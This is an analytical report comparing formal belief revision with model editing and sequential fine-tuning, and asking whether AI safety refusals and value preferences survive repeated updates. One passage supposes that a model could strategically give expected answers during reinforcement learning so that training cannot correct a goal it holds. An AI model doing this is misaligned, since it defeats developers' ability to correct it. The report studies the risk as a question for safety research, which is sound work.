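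Even if designers are certain of h and the agent has nothing to learn about it, protecting h can make the agent give up true beliefs about other things. In the earlier example of the worried users, the assistant kept a moral judgment by dropping a true medical fact. It would have dropped the same fact if the judgment had been correct and one of the other premises false.

### Using different rules for different updates

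Booth and Meyer advise choosing the revision operator by context, and Liberatore (2021), in *On Mixed Iterated Revisions*, supports this with an example in which one agent needs two operators. A friend tells a hunter about a strange bird in a thicket, and the village postman adds that he saw something red there. The hunter finds no bird and decides that both were joking. He should now stop believing in the red thing too, as natural revision requires. A policeman then tells him that it is illegal to hunt red animals. This is a general rule from a reliable source, so the hunter should revise by it lexicographically, in case a red animal turns up after all.

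An agent's beliefs are not especially hard to compute when it mixes rules. Liberatore shows that for most mixtures, the number of consistency checks needed to work them out grows only polynomially with the length of the sequence.

One possible policy for the assistant is to use lexicographic revision for considered corrections and natural revision for routine edits. Suppose its designers issue h as a correction, and c and d then arrive as routine edits. The table shows how many of the 255 inputs h survives after each step.

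| After | Mixed policy | Natural throughout | Lexicographic throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| h | 240 | 225 | 240 |
| c | 240 | 225 | 204 |
| d | 240 | 225 | 170 |

The correction puts every world where h is true ahead of every world where h is false, and no later edit that leaves h in place can change that order. If h later turned out to be wrong, the designers could issue an equally durable correction to not-h. If every revision were natural instead, the next surprise after that correction would probably bring h back.

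The policy also makes testing easier. A routine edit that h survives never moves a world where h is false ahead of a previously more plausible world where h is true. So if h would survive an edit had only the corrections been made, it also survives that edit in the actual state. Designers therefore need to test h only against combinations of corrections, and five corrections have 31 combinations.

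But the assistant still learns poorly from routine edits. In the example, it drops c when d arrives. If it had used lexicographic revision throughout, it would have believed all three standards. If an important fact arrives as a routine edit, the next surprise may remove it. Treating such facts as corrections would make them last, but corrections can combine to erode h.

The policy also depends on somebody sorting the updates correctly, which Liberatore sets aside as a separate problem. If the assistant treats an operator's passing remark as a considered correction, h can erode, but an unrelated surprise can bring the old judgment back if the assistant treats a real correction as a routine edit.

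An update's wording doesn't show whether it is a routine edit or a considered correction, because "never deceive the user" could be a passing remark or the result of a long review. If senders label their own updates, a manipulative user will label everything a considered correction. If the assistant decides, its decision will depend on its beliefs about who sent the message and why, and other messages can change those beliefs. Designers could instead reserve corrections for a channel that only they can use. But their own mistakes would then get the strongest protection, and a user who found a real flaw in the assistant's standards could make only routine edits.

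## How far does editing or fine-tuning a model resemble belief revision?

Developers usually change a trained language model by *fine-tuning* it, which means continuing its training on new examples, or by *model editing*. In model editing, they alter some of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to change its answer to one question. Either could count as a revision, but a language model has no explicit belief set or plausibility ordering. The results about protected judgments apply to it only if something else in the model serves those functions.

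### What would have to correspond

Four parts of the theory need a counterpart:

- An input sentence: in model editing, the developer chooses a statement that the model should produce. A fine-tuning run may contain thousands of examples that no single sentence sums up.
- Success: the model should give the new answer afterwards. Editing methods aim for this, but one step of fine-tuning may change the weights too little to alter any answer.
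- Logical closure: the model should also accept whatever follows from its answers.
- An ordering: a single ranking of worlds should account for the model's responses to every possible update.

### Training a small network as repeated revision

Aravanis proves that a series of revisions can reproduce the training of some networks far simpler than language models. These networks take a string of 0s and 1s as input and output 0 or 1. Each possible input represents a world, and the network's belief set consists of whatever is true in all the worlds for which it outputs 1. Each change to the weights then takes the network from one belief set to the next.

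In one example, a network with three inputs learns to output 1 when at least two of them are 1. It starts by outputting 1 for all eight combinations, so its belief set contains only logical truths. It first stops outputting 1 for 000, then for 001, and finally for 010 and 100.

Aravanis shows that a lexicographic revision followed by a *moderate contraction* can reproduce every such step. Contraction removes a belief without adding its negation, and moderate contraction is the version that matches lexicographic revision. If some combinations have the output 1 both before and after a step, revising by a sentence true only for them removes the combinations that changed from 1 to 0. Contracting by a sentence false only for the combinations that changed from 0 to 1 then adds them. If no combination keeps the output 1, a single revision by the new belief set is enough.

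The proof assumes, in effect, that no combination's output changes more than once during training. This condition held in the three-input example and in a network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones using 30 images, but Aravanis notes that the design of such networks doesn't guarantee it.

For the revision step, the proof uses only the AGM recipe and CR2, so natural or restrained revision would work equally well, and the theorem doesn't show that training follows lexicographic revision in particular. The theorem also can't be used to make predictions, because the two sentences come from comparing the network before and after each step, not directly from the training examples. And it excludes the case that matters most for protection, in which a network learns an answer and later loses it, because that output changes twice.

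Language models raise further problems for the comparison. In Aravanis's networks, a world is an input to the network, not a way the correct moral standards might be. The belief set is logically closed by definition, because it contains every consequence of the function the network computes. A language model produces text, which can affirm two claims and reject what follows from them.

In *Iterated Belief Change as Learning*, Schwind, Inoue and colleagues build a learning method for binary classification from the improvement operators described in the previous section. Aravanis describes the method as competitive with standard machine learning. Improvement suits fine-tuning better than Success does, since one example may not be enough to change a model's answer. But under improvement, a model can keep a judgment after an update and still need fewer repetitions than before to lose it, so developers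 would have to test different amounts of the same update.

### A test that needs only the model's answers

Developers can replace the formal notion of protection with a behavioural test of whether the model still gives the judgment after update X. They can also test for erosion directly by applying X to one copy of the model, Y to a second, and Y followed by X to a third. If the first two copies still give the judgment and the third does not, Y has eroded the judgment's protection against X.

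Deciding what counts as giving a judgment is harder. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses about 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from Wikipedia sections on controversies. In each pair, one prompt asks the model to explain why it believes one side, and the other asks why it believes the opposite. A second model scores how well the two responses agree, from 0 to 100. Among models from 2025 and earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored highest, at 69, but it refused 30% of the prompts, and the benchmark counts a pair of refusals as full agreement.

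A low score may mean only that a model treats the prompts as writing exercises. Even so, developers who test with only one framing could conclude that an update removed a judgment that a different framing would have brought out. They would need to use the same set of framings before and after the update and compare how often the model gives the judgment.

### Editing a moral judgment

Model editing comes closest to revision by a sentence. A method called ROME finds the layers of a language model most responsible for recalling a fact, then adds the product of two vectors to a weight matrix in one of those layers. It computes this change from the subject of the sentence and the desired answer, and is designed to leave other facts unchanged. Other methods compute how fine-tuning would change the weights, then use a small separate network trained to turn that change into a more precise edit.

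Researchers test edited models in ways that roughly match requirements from belief revision.

| Test of the edited model | Nearest requirement |
|---|---|
| It gives the new answer to the edited question | Success |
| It gives the same answer when the wording changes | Congruence |
| It uses the new answer in related questions | Closure |
| Its answers on unrelated subjects stay the same | Parikh's axiom |

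Few studies edit moral judgments instead of facts (the next section covers fine-tuning on safety and values). In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) wrote more than 1,200 moral edits, such as changing what cheating on an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity", and tested them mainly on GPT2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model. ROME produced the new judgment almost every time for the original wording, but only 27% of the time when the action was reworded. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, produced it for 86% of the reworded actions.

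ROME therefore achieves Success but often violates Congruence, probably because it ties the edit to the words for the action. But some of the rewordings are only loosely equivalent. "Bending the rules during an exam" doesn't have to mean cheating, so a different answer is not always a fault. The edits also don't strictly contradict the old judgments, since cheating can be both creative and dishonest.

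Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, tried to change a model's judgment of an action, or its behaviour in a scenario, without changing its responses to any other input. They found that such edits can also shift the model's moral behaviour across many other scenarios, for better or worse. An edit that never mentions honesty could therefore still affect the model's honesty.

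Closure is doubtful even for facts. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) taught models to name things in photographs, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument. Most editing methods succeeded more than 90% of the time, but the edited models scored only 7–28% on related questions, such as where people play the instrument at weddings. In a sample of one model's answers to text-only questions, editing corrected 48, damaged 61 and left 367 unchanged. Some failures reflect facts the model never knew, which would not violate closure, but learning the name did little to help the models use what they did know.

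A model that doesn't draw consequences from what it accepts may keep a judgment for a bad reason. It could accept every premise of an argument against honesty and still endorse honesty because it never combines the premises. For the same reason, teaching it "never deceive the user" might not stop it from claiming to be human.

### What happens over thousands of edits?

The longest experiments use factual edits. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made 8,000 edits, one at a time, to models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Their method, also called HiEdit, chooses which layers to change for each edit, while the older methods always change the same layers. The table gives the accuracy of one model, Llama-3-8B, after all the edits, averaged over the original questions and reworded versions.

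| Method | All edits | Earliest edits |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 36% | 38% |
| ROME | 3% | 3% |
| AlphaEdit | 15% | 9% |
| RLEdit | 80% | 71% |
| HiEdit | 81% | 75% |

In runs of up to 20,000 edits, the older methods became markedly worse at preserving the first 500 edits after about 5,000 edits. One early edit changed the model's answer about who built a particular ship to Bethlehem Steel. After 8,000 edits with RLEdit, the model named the wrong company, although it still correctly answered a recently edited question about a ferry. With HiEdit, it still named Bethlehem Steel after 20,000 edits. These are single examples, but they are consistent with the averages.

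Nikandrou and colleagues found a much larger gap in runs of at most 250 edits. Three methods that fine-tune the model's own weights scored 54–57% on the latest quarter of the edits and 9–19% on the earliest quarter. Another method, WISE, keeps the original and edited weights separate and sends each question to one or the other. It scored about 25–31% on both quarters, so it showed no clear bias toward recent edits, but its accuracy was low.

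The advantage of recent edits resembles lexicographic revision, but an agent using that rule would keep both the fact about the ship and the fact about the ferry, because they don't conflict. Natural and restrained revision would do far worse than the best editing methods if each edit corrected a mistake and the model initially found any two corrections together less plausible than either alone. Each new correction would then bring back the previous mistake, as in the earlier example where the assistant was wrong about both honesty and the user's age. After 8,000 edits, only the last correction would remain.

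The best editors therefore come closer to lexicographic revision, but they lose information for a different reason. Changes to the same weights interfere with each other even when the facts are logically unrelated, so testing updates one at a time can miss serious damage. In Ripa and Davies's experiments, a single ROME edit barely affected the model's other moral judgments, although they consider their test limited. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 8,000 ROME edits cut a different model's accuracy on unrelated questions from 39% to less than 1%.

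Nothing in AGM corresponds to this kind of collapse. An agent that loses a judgment through revision still has a consistent set of beliefs, whereas a badly over-edited model may lose the judgment without adopting the opposite one and produce only strings of repeated words.

How developers group the edits may matter as well, and belief revision doesn't define what counts as one update. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 20,000 edits in batches of 100, and AlphaEdit scored 86% on the edited questions. When Wang and colleagues made edits from the same dataset one at a time, it scored 16% after 8,000 edits. The two teams used different versions of the model, so batching may not explain the whole difference.

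### How early edits can help later ones

Ma and colleagues also found that early edits can make later ones more successful. The second half of a series of edits worked better when run after the first half than when run by itself.

The effect depends on *normalisation*. For each edit, the method calculates the direction the layer's output should move, then subtracts the average direction of all edits so far and divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes what the edits have in common, so the remaining changes overlap less. The estimates of the average and standard deviation improve as more edits arrive. Ma and colleagues prove that, on average, changes from unrelated edits become nearly perpendicular if the distribution of directions drifts less and less over time.

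In one test, the method scored 79% on the edited questions with normalisation. Without it, the method scored 39%, the same as the unedited model. Replacing the practice edits at the start with medical ones changed the scores by an average of 0.43 percentage points, so the content of the early edits mattered little.

Under the three rules for repeated revision, by contrast, an early input affects later revisions only through the worlds it favours. If the editing process has a counterpart to an epistemic state, it must include the running averages as well as the weights. Two developers could start with identical models and make the same edit but get different results because their software had recorded different past edits. So a developer could not tell from the model alone how the next edit would affect a protected judgment.

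### Can a model influence its own updates?

Belief revision takes each input as given. This is a reasonable assumption for model editing and for fine-tuning on fixed examples, where developers choose the target text. But in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the updates depend partly on the model's own answers.

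In principle, a model could reason about how its answers in training will shape its later behaviour, and choose answers that protect goals it believes its developers want it to have. It could protect bad goals in the same way.

A model that acted on such reasoning could protect a judgment without rejecting any input. If training penalised answers based on that judgment, the model could give the expected answers instead, so the grader would have nothing to correct. In screened revision, the agent rejects an input after it arrives, whereas this model would prevent the input from arising. Developers who asked the model about the judgment might get only the expected answer, so they would also have to check how it behaves when it has no reason to think its answers will affect its training.

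## Do safety behaviour and value preferences survive a series of fine-tunes?

The longest editing experiments tested facts, while studies of safety behaviour and values have fine-tuned small open models two to five times in a row. The models usually become less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data have nothing to do with harm. Value preferences last longer under some training methods than others.

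### Three harmless tasks in six orders

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in turn: completing Python code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They used 5,000 examples per task and tried all six task orders. Before and after training, they gave each model 240 harmful requests, and a separate model judged whether the responses complied.

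On average, compliance rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Compliance ended above its starting level in every task order, but how much it rose depended heavily on which task came last.

| Last of the three tasks | Mistral complies | Llama complies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Code | 62.5% | 22.1% |
| German summaries | 68.2% | 30.9% |
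| Science questions | 75.4% | 47.7% |

When the science questions came first, they raised Llama's compliance only from 5.8% to 10.4%. When they came after the other two tasks, they raised it from 30.4% to 43.3% in one order and 52.1% in the other. The earlier tasks had therefore made Llama's refusals more vulnerable to the same training, as in erosion, although they had also removed some refusals directly. Mistral showed the opposite pattern, with the science questions raising compliance by 13 points when they came first but by only four or eight when they came last.

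The same training made both models more willing to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama refused 72.4% of a difficult set of such requests before the three tasks and 12.3% after them. The training may therefore have weakened a general tendency to refuse more than it weakened the models' judgment about harm, and for Llama part of the change was an improvement.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, ran a longer series. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn, and measured safety with a score that averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from bias. The score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9. The order hardly mattered here, as the score after the first three domains was between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders.

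The format of the training data may partly explain why some tasks do more damage than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculated how strongly each example in a harmless dataset would change a model's weights, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on different fifths of the data. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples that would change the weights most, but only to 5.8% after training on those near the middle. The damaging examples were typically questions with very short answers, whereas the model usually gives long ones. Science questions may fit that description, though this would not explain why they did Llama so little harm when it was trained on them first.

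Bach and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the size of the fall that Guo and colleagues report. Even with perfect marks for refusals and bias, a model would need 74% for truthfulness to average 91.4. The models Bach and colleagues fine-tuned got between 38% and 50% on the same truthfulness benchmark, although the two teams may have scored it differently.

### Interference without conflict

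None of this training contradicted the models' refusals, since a German summary is no evidence that a model should answer a harmful request. In the formal theory, if a judgment about harm survives every consistent update about German, it also survives any series of such updates.

The models do not meet that condition, because fine-tuning on a single harmless task is enough to change some of their answers, and the content of the task does not explain why. The training adjusts weights that the refusals also depend on, so it can interfere with refusals even when the task does not conflict with them. The three rules were not designed to describe this interference, because they describe how an agent responds to the content of an input.

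Supposing that the model's plausibility ordering links German to harm is a weak defence of the rules. The links would have to differ between Mistral and Llama, and anyone could choose such links afterwards to fit any result.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used facts instead of values to work out how one kind of interference arises. They trained a language model on invented biographies in two groups, A and B, and then on biographies of new people whose details overlapped only with group B's. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then slowly declined.

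A much simpler network reproduces this. It stores each fact under a *key*, a vector

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

where μ is common to all facts, e is particular to one fact, and α measures how much the keys share. Training on a new fact moves the network's internal representation of every old fact in proportion to the overlap between their keys, which is about α. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, these pushes point in the same direction, and all the old representations move together at a speed proportional to α.

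The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the network now tends to give answers from the wrong part of the vocabulary. Once it has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift starts to reduce its accuracy on them too. If the network has a normalisation layer, which fixes the size of each representation, further training on the new facts then reverses the shift. Other changes, which differ for each old fact, keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

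The sudden collapse is therefore a loss of access to facts that the network still stores, whereas the slow decline reflects damage to the facts themselves. A single test cannot distinguish the two. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an earlier task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps, although the model still had the knowledge needed for it. The paper describes the same pattern in safety training, so some refusal behaviour that seems lost may still be stored in the model.

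Under lexicographic revision, too, a defeated judgment stays in the stack, but it returns only when newer inputs rule out something that had displaced it. In Palit and colleagues' experiment, the old facts come back while the model continues training on the same new data.

Bach and colleagues' results suggest a different parallel, this one with natural revision. The most damaging examples moved their models' outputs away from those of the safety-trained version and towards those of the original pretrained model. Under natural revision, an old judgment can also return after a late correction. But it returns only if the input is surprising, and these examples did not contradict anything the safety training had taught.

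### Does replaying safety examples help?

Developers can mix a few examples of safe behaviour into each new round of training, a method called *replay*. They can also use such examples for *output matching*, which penalises the model when its output probabilities differ from the original model's. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested each method separately. They added 500 examples to each task, 350 pairing a harmful request with a refusal and 150 pairing a harmless request with a helpful answer. The table gives averages over three of the six orders.

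| Training | Mistral complies with harmful requests | Mistral refuses harmless ones | Llama complies with harmful requests | Llama refuses harmless ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Three tasks, no defence | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With output matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

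The harmless requests in the table come from the difficult set. On an easier set, replay raised Llama's refusals from 4.8% to 24.9%, while output matching left them at 4.5%. The models learned the three tasks about equally well with or without these defences, so a developer who checked only task performance would miss the extra refusals. Making half of the replayed examples harmless reduced Mistral's refusals of difficult harmless requests by 11 to 15 points, but raised harmful compliance by one to six points. (That test used replay and output matching together, in two orders.)

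Replay is the closest counterpart to re-asserting a judgment repeatedly throughout every task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado included only harmful requests that the original model already refused, so the examples reinforced existing behaviour. Re-asserting a judgment that the agent still holds has no effect under natural revision but a large effect under lexicographic revision. In this respect the results are closer to lexicographic revision.

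Replay preserved Mistral's old refusals, but it also made the model refuse harmful requests that it used to answer, along with two-thirds of the difficult harmless ones. In the formal theory, re-asserting a judgment never changes what the judgment covers. But a model generalises from its training examples, so repeating them can widen the behaviour, as if repeated reminders never to deceive users had made an assistant refuse to write fiction.

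Output matching, by contrast, preserves the original model's faults. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests because the original model did. The method has the same weakness as natural revision, which protects mistaken founding judgments as well as sound ones.

Similar refusals can also have different internal causes. Earlier research had found a direction in models' activations that strongly influences whether they refuse. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado located this direction in each fine-tuned version of Llama and removed it. This eliminated 71% of refusals in the version trained with output matching but only 6% in the version trained with replay. Two models that refuse equally often could therefore respond differently to the next fine-tune, just as two agents with the same beliefs can respond differently to the next input. Nobody has yet tested whether these two versions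 of Llama do.

Training data can also directly contradict safe behaviour. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it once on maths problems. In some runs, they replaced 10% or 20% of the problems with harmful requests and harmful answers. The table shows how often the model then complied with harmful requests.

| Defence | Maths only | One-tenth harmful | One-fifth harmful |
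|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Matching the safe model's outputs on stored safety examples | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Removing the part of each weight change that works against stored safety examples | 0.9% | 16.6% | Not tested |
| Matching the safe model's internal states on the new data | 2.7% | 2.7% | 55.6% |

Removing part of each weight change works well against interference, but less well when the new data contradict the old behaviour. Matching outputs on stored safety examples works in both cases. With output matching, the model hardly learns from the harmful examples, so in practice the method resembles rejecting the input, as in screened revision. Output matching also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.3% to 14.4% when a tenth of the data were harmful.

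Harmless fine-tuning tasks vary widely in how much they weaken safety behaviour. With no defence, the model complied with 6.2% of harmful requests after training to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and with 66.0% after training on maths. When a tenth of the data were harmful, the choice of task made almost no difference: the model complied with 78.3% of harmful requests after film reviews and 76.7% after maths.

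Over several fine-tunes, simply mixing in safety data can be much less effective than Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results suggest. When Guo and colleagues included 10% safety examples in each domain's data, the model's safety score still fell to 50.9 after five domains. Their method, also called SafeAnchor, kept it at 81.6. It identifies the directions in which weight changes most affect safety, removes most of each update's component along those directions, and adds safety training if refusals fall too far. Even with SafeAnchor, the score dropped by about two points per fine-tune, which would add up over a long series.

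Bach and colleagues' defence needs no safety examples. In each batch of training data, they kept only the fifth of the examples whose effect on the weights was closest to the median. Over a series of four tasks, this reduced average compliance with harmful requests from 36.7% to 10.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.2% to 18.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. Keeping a random fifth reduced it only to 31.1% and 31.9%. The defence also works by rejecting inputs, but it selects them by how much they would change the model, regardless of their content.

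### Which training methods overwrite a value preference?

Fine-tuning can also change a model's values directly. Four training methods appear in the experiments:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers.
- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.
- *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) has the model produce several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.
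- *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) trains the model to score well with a second model that predicts human preferences, and penalises it for straying too far from where it started.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used American survey questions that most Democrats answer one way and most Republicans another. They gave 11 copies of Llama-3.1-8B preferences ranging from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic through SFT, then trained each copy again on different mixtures of the two parties' answers.

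A second round of SFT overwrote the political preference from the first. Models favoured neither party once between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic, whatever their initial preference. Models trained with DPO kept more of their old preference. They changed little when the new data was balanced, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. When the training included GRPO, some models did not become neutral with any mixture of answers.

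Overwriting is consistent with every revision rule that satisfies Success, not only with lexicographic revision, which gives the newest input priority. The new answers contradict the old ones on the same questions, and all of these rules give way to a direct contradiction. The mixtures are more informative. After SFT, the outcome depends on the new data and hardly at all on the old preference. This resembles Spohn's conditionalization, where a new input's firmness replaces the old firmness. After DPO, the outcome depends on both, as with improvement operators, where each opposing input only reduces the firmness that a judgment has built up.

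Liu and colleagues then tried to reverse the resulting preferences by training the models on the opposing party's answers or by telling them in the prompt to choose those answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched sides. The first figure in each cell is for models trained in two stages, and the second is for models trained in three.

| Preference after the first and last stages | Switched by further training | Switched by a prompt |
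|---|---|---|
| Republican, then Republican | 20, 25 | 2, 1 |
| Democratic, then Democratic | 26, 28 | 14, 11 |
| Republican, then Democratic | 37, 83 | 2, 6 |
| Democratic, then Republican | 35, 62 | 6, 6 |
| Neutral, then Democratic | 29, 41 | 39, 54 |
| Neutral, then Republican | 36, 44 | 10, 15 |

Preferences that stayed the same across stages resisted further training best. This resembles accumulating rank under Darwiche and Pearl's operator, where each reassertion makes a judgment firmer. But accumulated rank would make reversed preferences easier to dislodge by any means, including prompts, and they resisted prompts about as well as unchanged ones did. Resistance to prompts depended more on whether the model had a clear preference after its first stage, even if that preference was the opposite of its final one.

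Relearning could also explain the results on further training, because when a preference has been reversed, the opposing answers are the ones the model learned in its first stage. The figures are also uneven. After three stages, further training switched 84% of answers in models that had gone from Republican to neutral, but only 26% in those that had gone from Democratic to neutral.

Developers usually apply SFT first and preference training afterwards, and the first stage seems to set most of a model's values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' stances on 11 topics during training. In one Llama model, SFT on real chat conversations raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of that training. Later preference training on two widely used datasets usually changed the models' stances much less, although in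 one case it raised the probability of a supportive stance on climate change by 27 points.

The stability came partly from the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually express the same values and differ in style. When Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs with opposing stances, DPO did change the models' stances, most strongly when the new data favoured a stance that SFT had already made likely. PPO still changed them very little, because it penalises moving away from the starting point. So when a value survives ordinary preference training, the training data may never have opposed it.

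### Values that the new data never mention

The experiment closest to a moral judgment concerns compassion for animals. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) further trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 synthetic texts about animal compassion, then applied SFT on either general helpfulness data or code. The model's score on 30 English questions about the treatment of animals fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after helpfulness training. After code training, it was 65.2%, which is not significantly different from 60.2%.

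Their explanation is that helpfulness and compassion share more of the model's internal representations than code and compassion do. However, fine-tuning on code with GRPO did lower the model's score on the full set of 114 questions in several languages, from an average of about 44% to 30.3%.

The subject matter of an update is a poor guide to which values it will affect. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines how fine-tuning on one value changes a model's behaviour on others, using 66 values. The model's internal activations while it applied the values predicted these side effects much better than written descriptions of the values did. Parikh's axiom uses shared vocabulary to decide which beliefs an update may affect, but in a model, two values described in different words may still be closely connected.

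Training data with no political content can still change a model's political preferences. Liu and colleagues had partisan models answer maths, general-knowledge and common-sense questions, and then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models came to lean the same way on the survey questions, a shift that screening the data for opinions would not have prevented.

Corrective training may also only partly reverse the effects of harmful training. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models' average score on a set of moral questions rose from −0.319 to 0.004 after harmful training, then fell to −0.238 after corrective training, reversing about three-quarters of the change. Under C2, by contrast, an agent that starts out believing h recovers all its original beliefs when h is re-asserted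 immediately after not-h.

The averages can also hide changes. On questions about authority, the average hardly moved after the harmful training, because models trained on trivia and models trained on code had shifted in opposite directions.

### Larger models and longer series

The tests of safety under sequential fine-tuning used models with at most 9 billion weights. In the largest, Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuning on Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's three tasks raised average compliance with harmful requests from 2.1% to 8.5%, and compliance rose more in the two smaller models. But larger models are not necessarily more resistant, since Guo and colleagues cite research in which they reverted more strongly to their pretrained behaviour after further fine-tuning.

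One comparison involves much larger models. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. These models scored much like the released versions on tests of misalignment, refusals and cheating at programming tasks. This supports Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion that SFT sets most of a model's behaviour, though the team warns that other model families may differ. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if developers kept fine-tuning the released models.

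Five fine-tunes are also far fewer than the thousands of edits in the experiments on facts. Palit and colleagues' work suggests that the length of a series matters, because a sudden loss may reverse while slow damage accumulates. Extrapolating from a short series could therefore overestimate or underestimate the loss in a longer one.

Refusals and survey answers are also weak evidence about moral judgments. Guo and colleagues describe earlier research in which safety training mainly affected the first few words of a model's answers, teaching it to begin with a refusal. A model could lose that habit and still explain correctly why a request is harmful, or keep refusing without being able to explain why. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model only had to give the number of an option, so a switched answer does not show whether it would also argue for its new choice.
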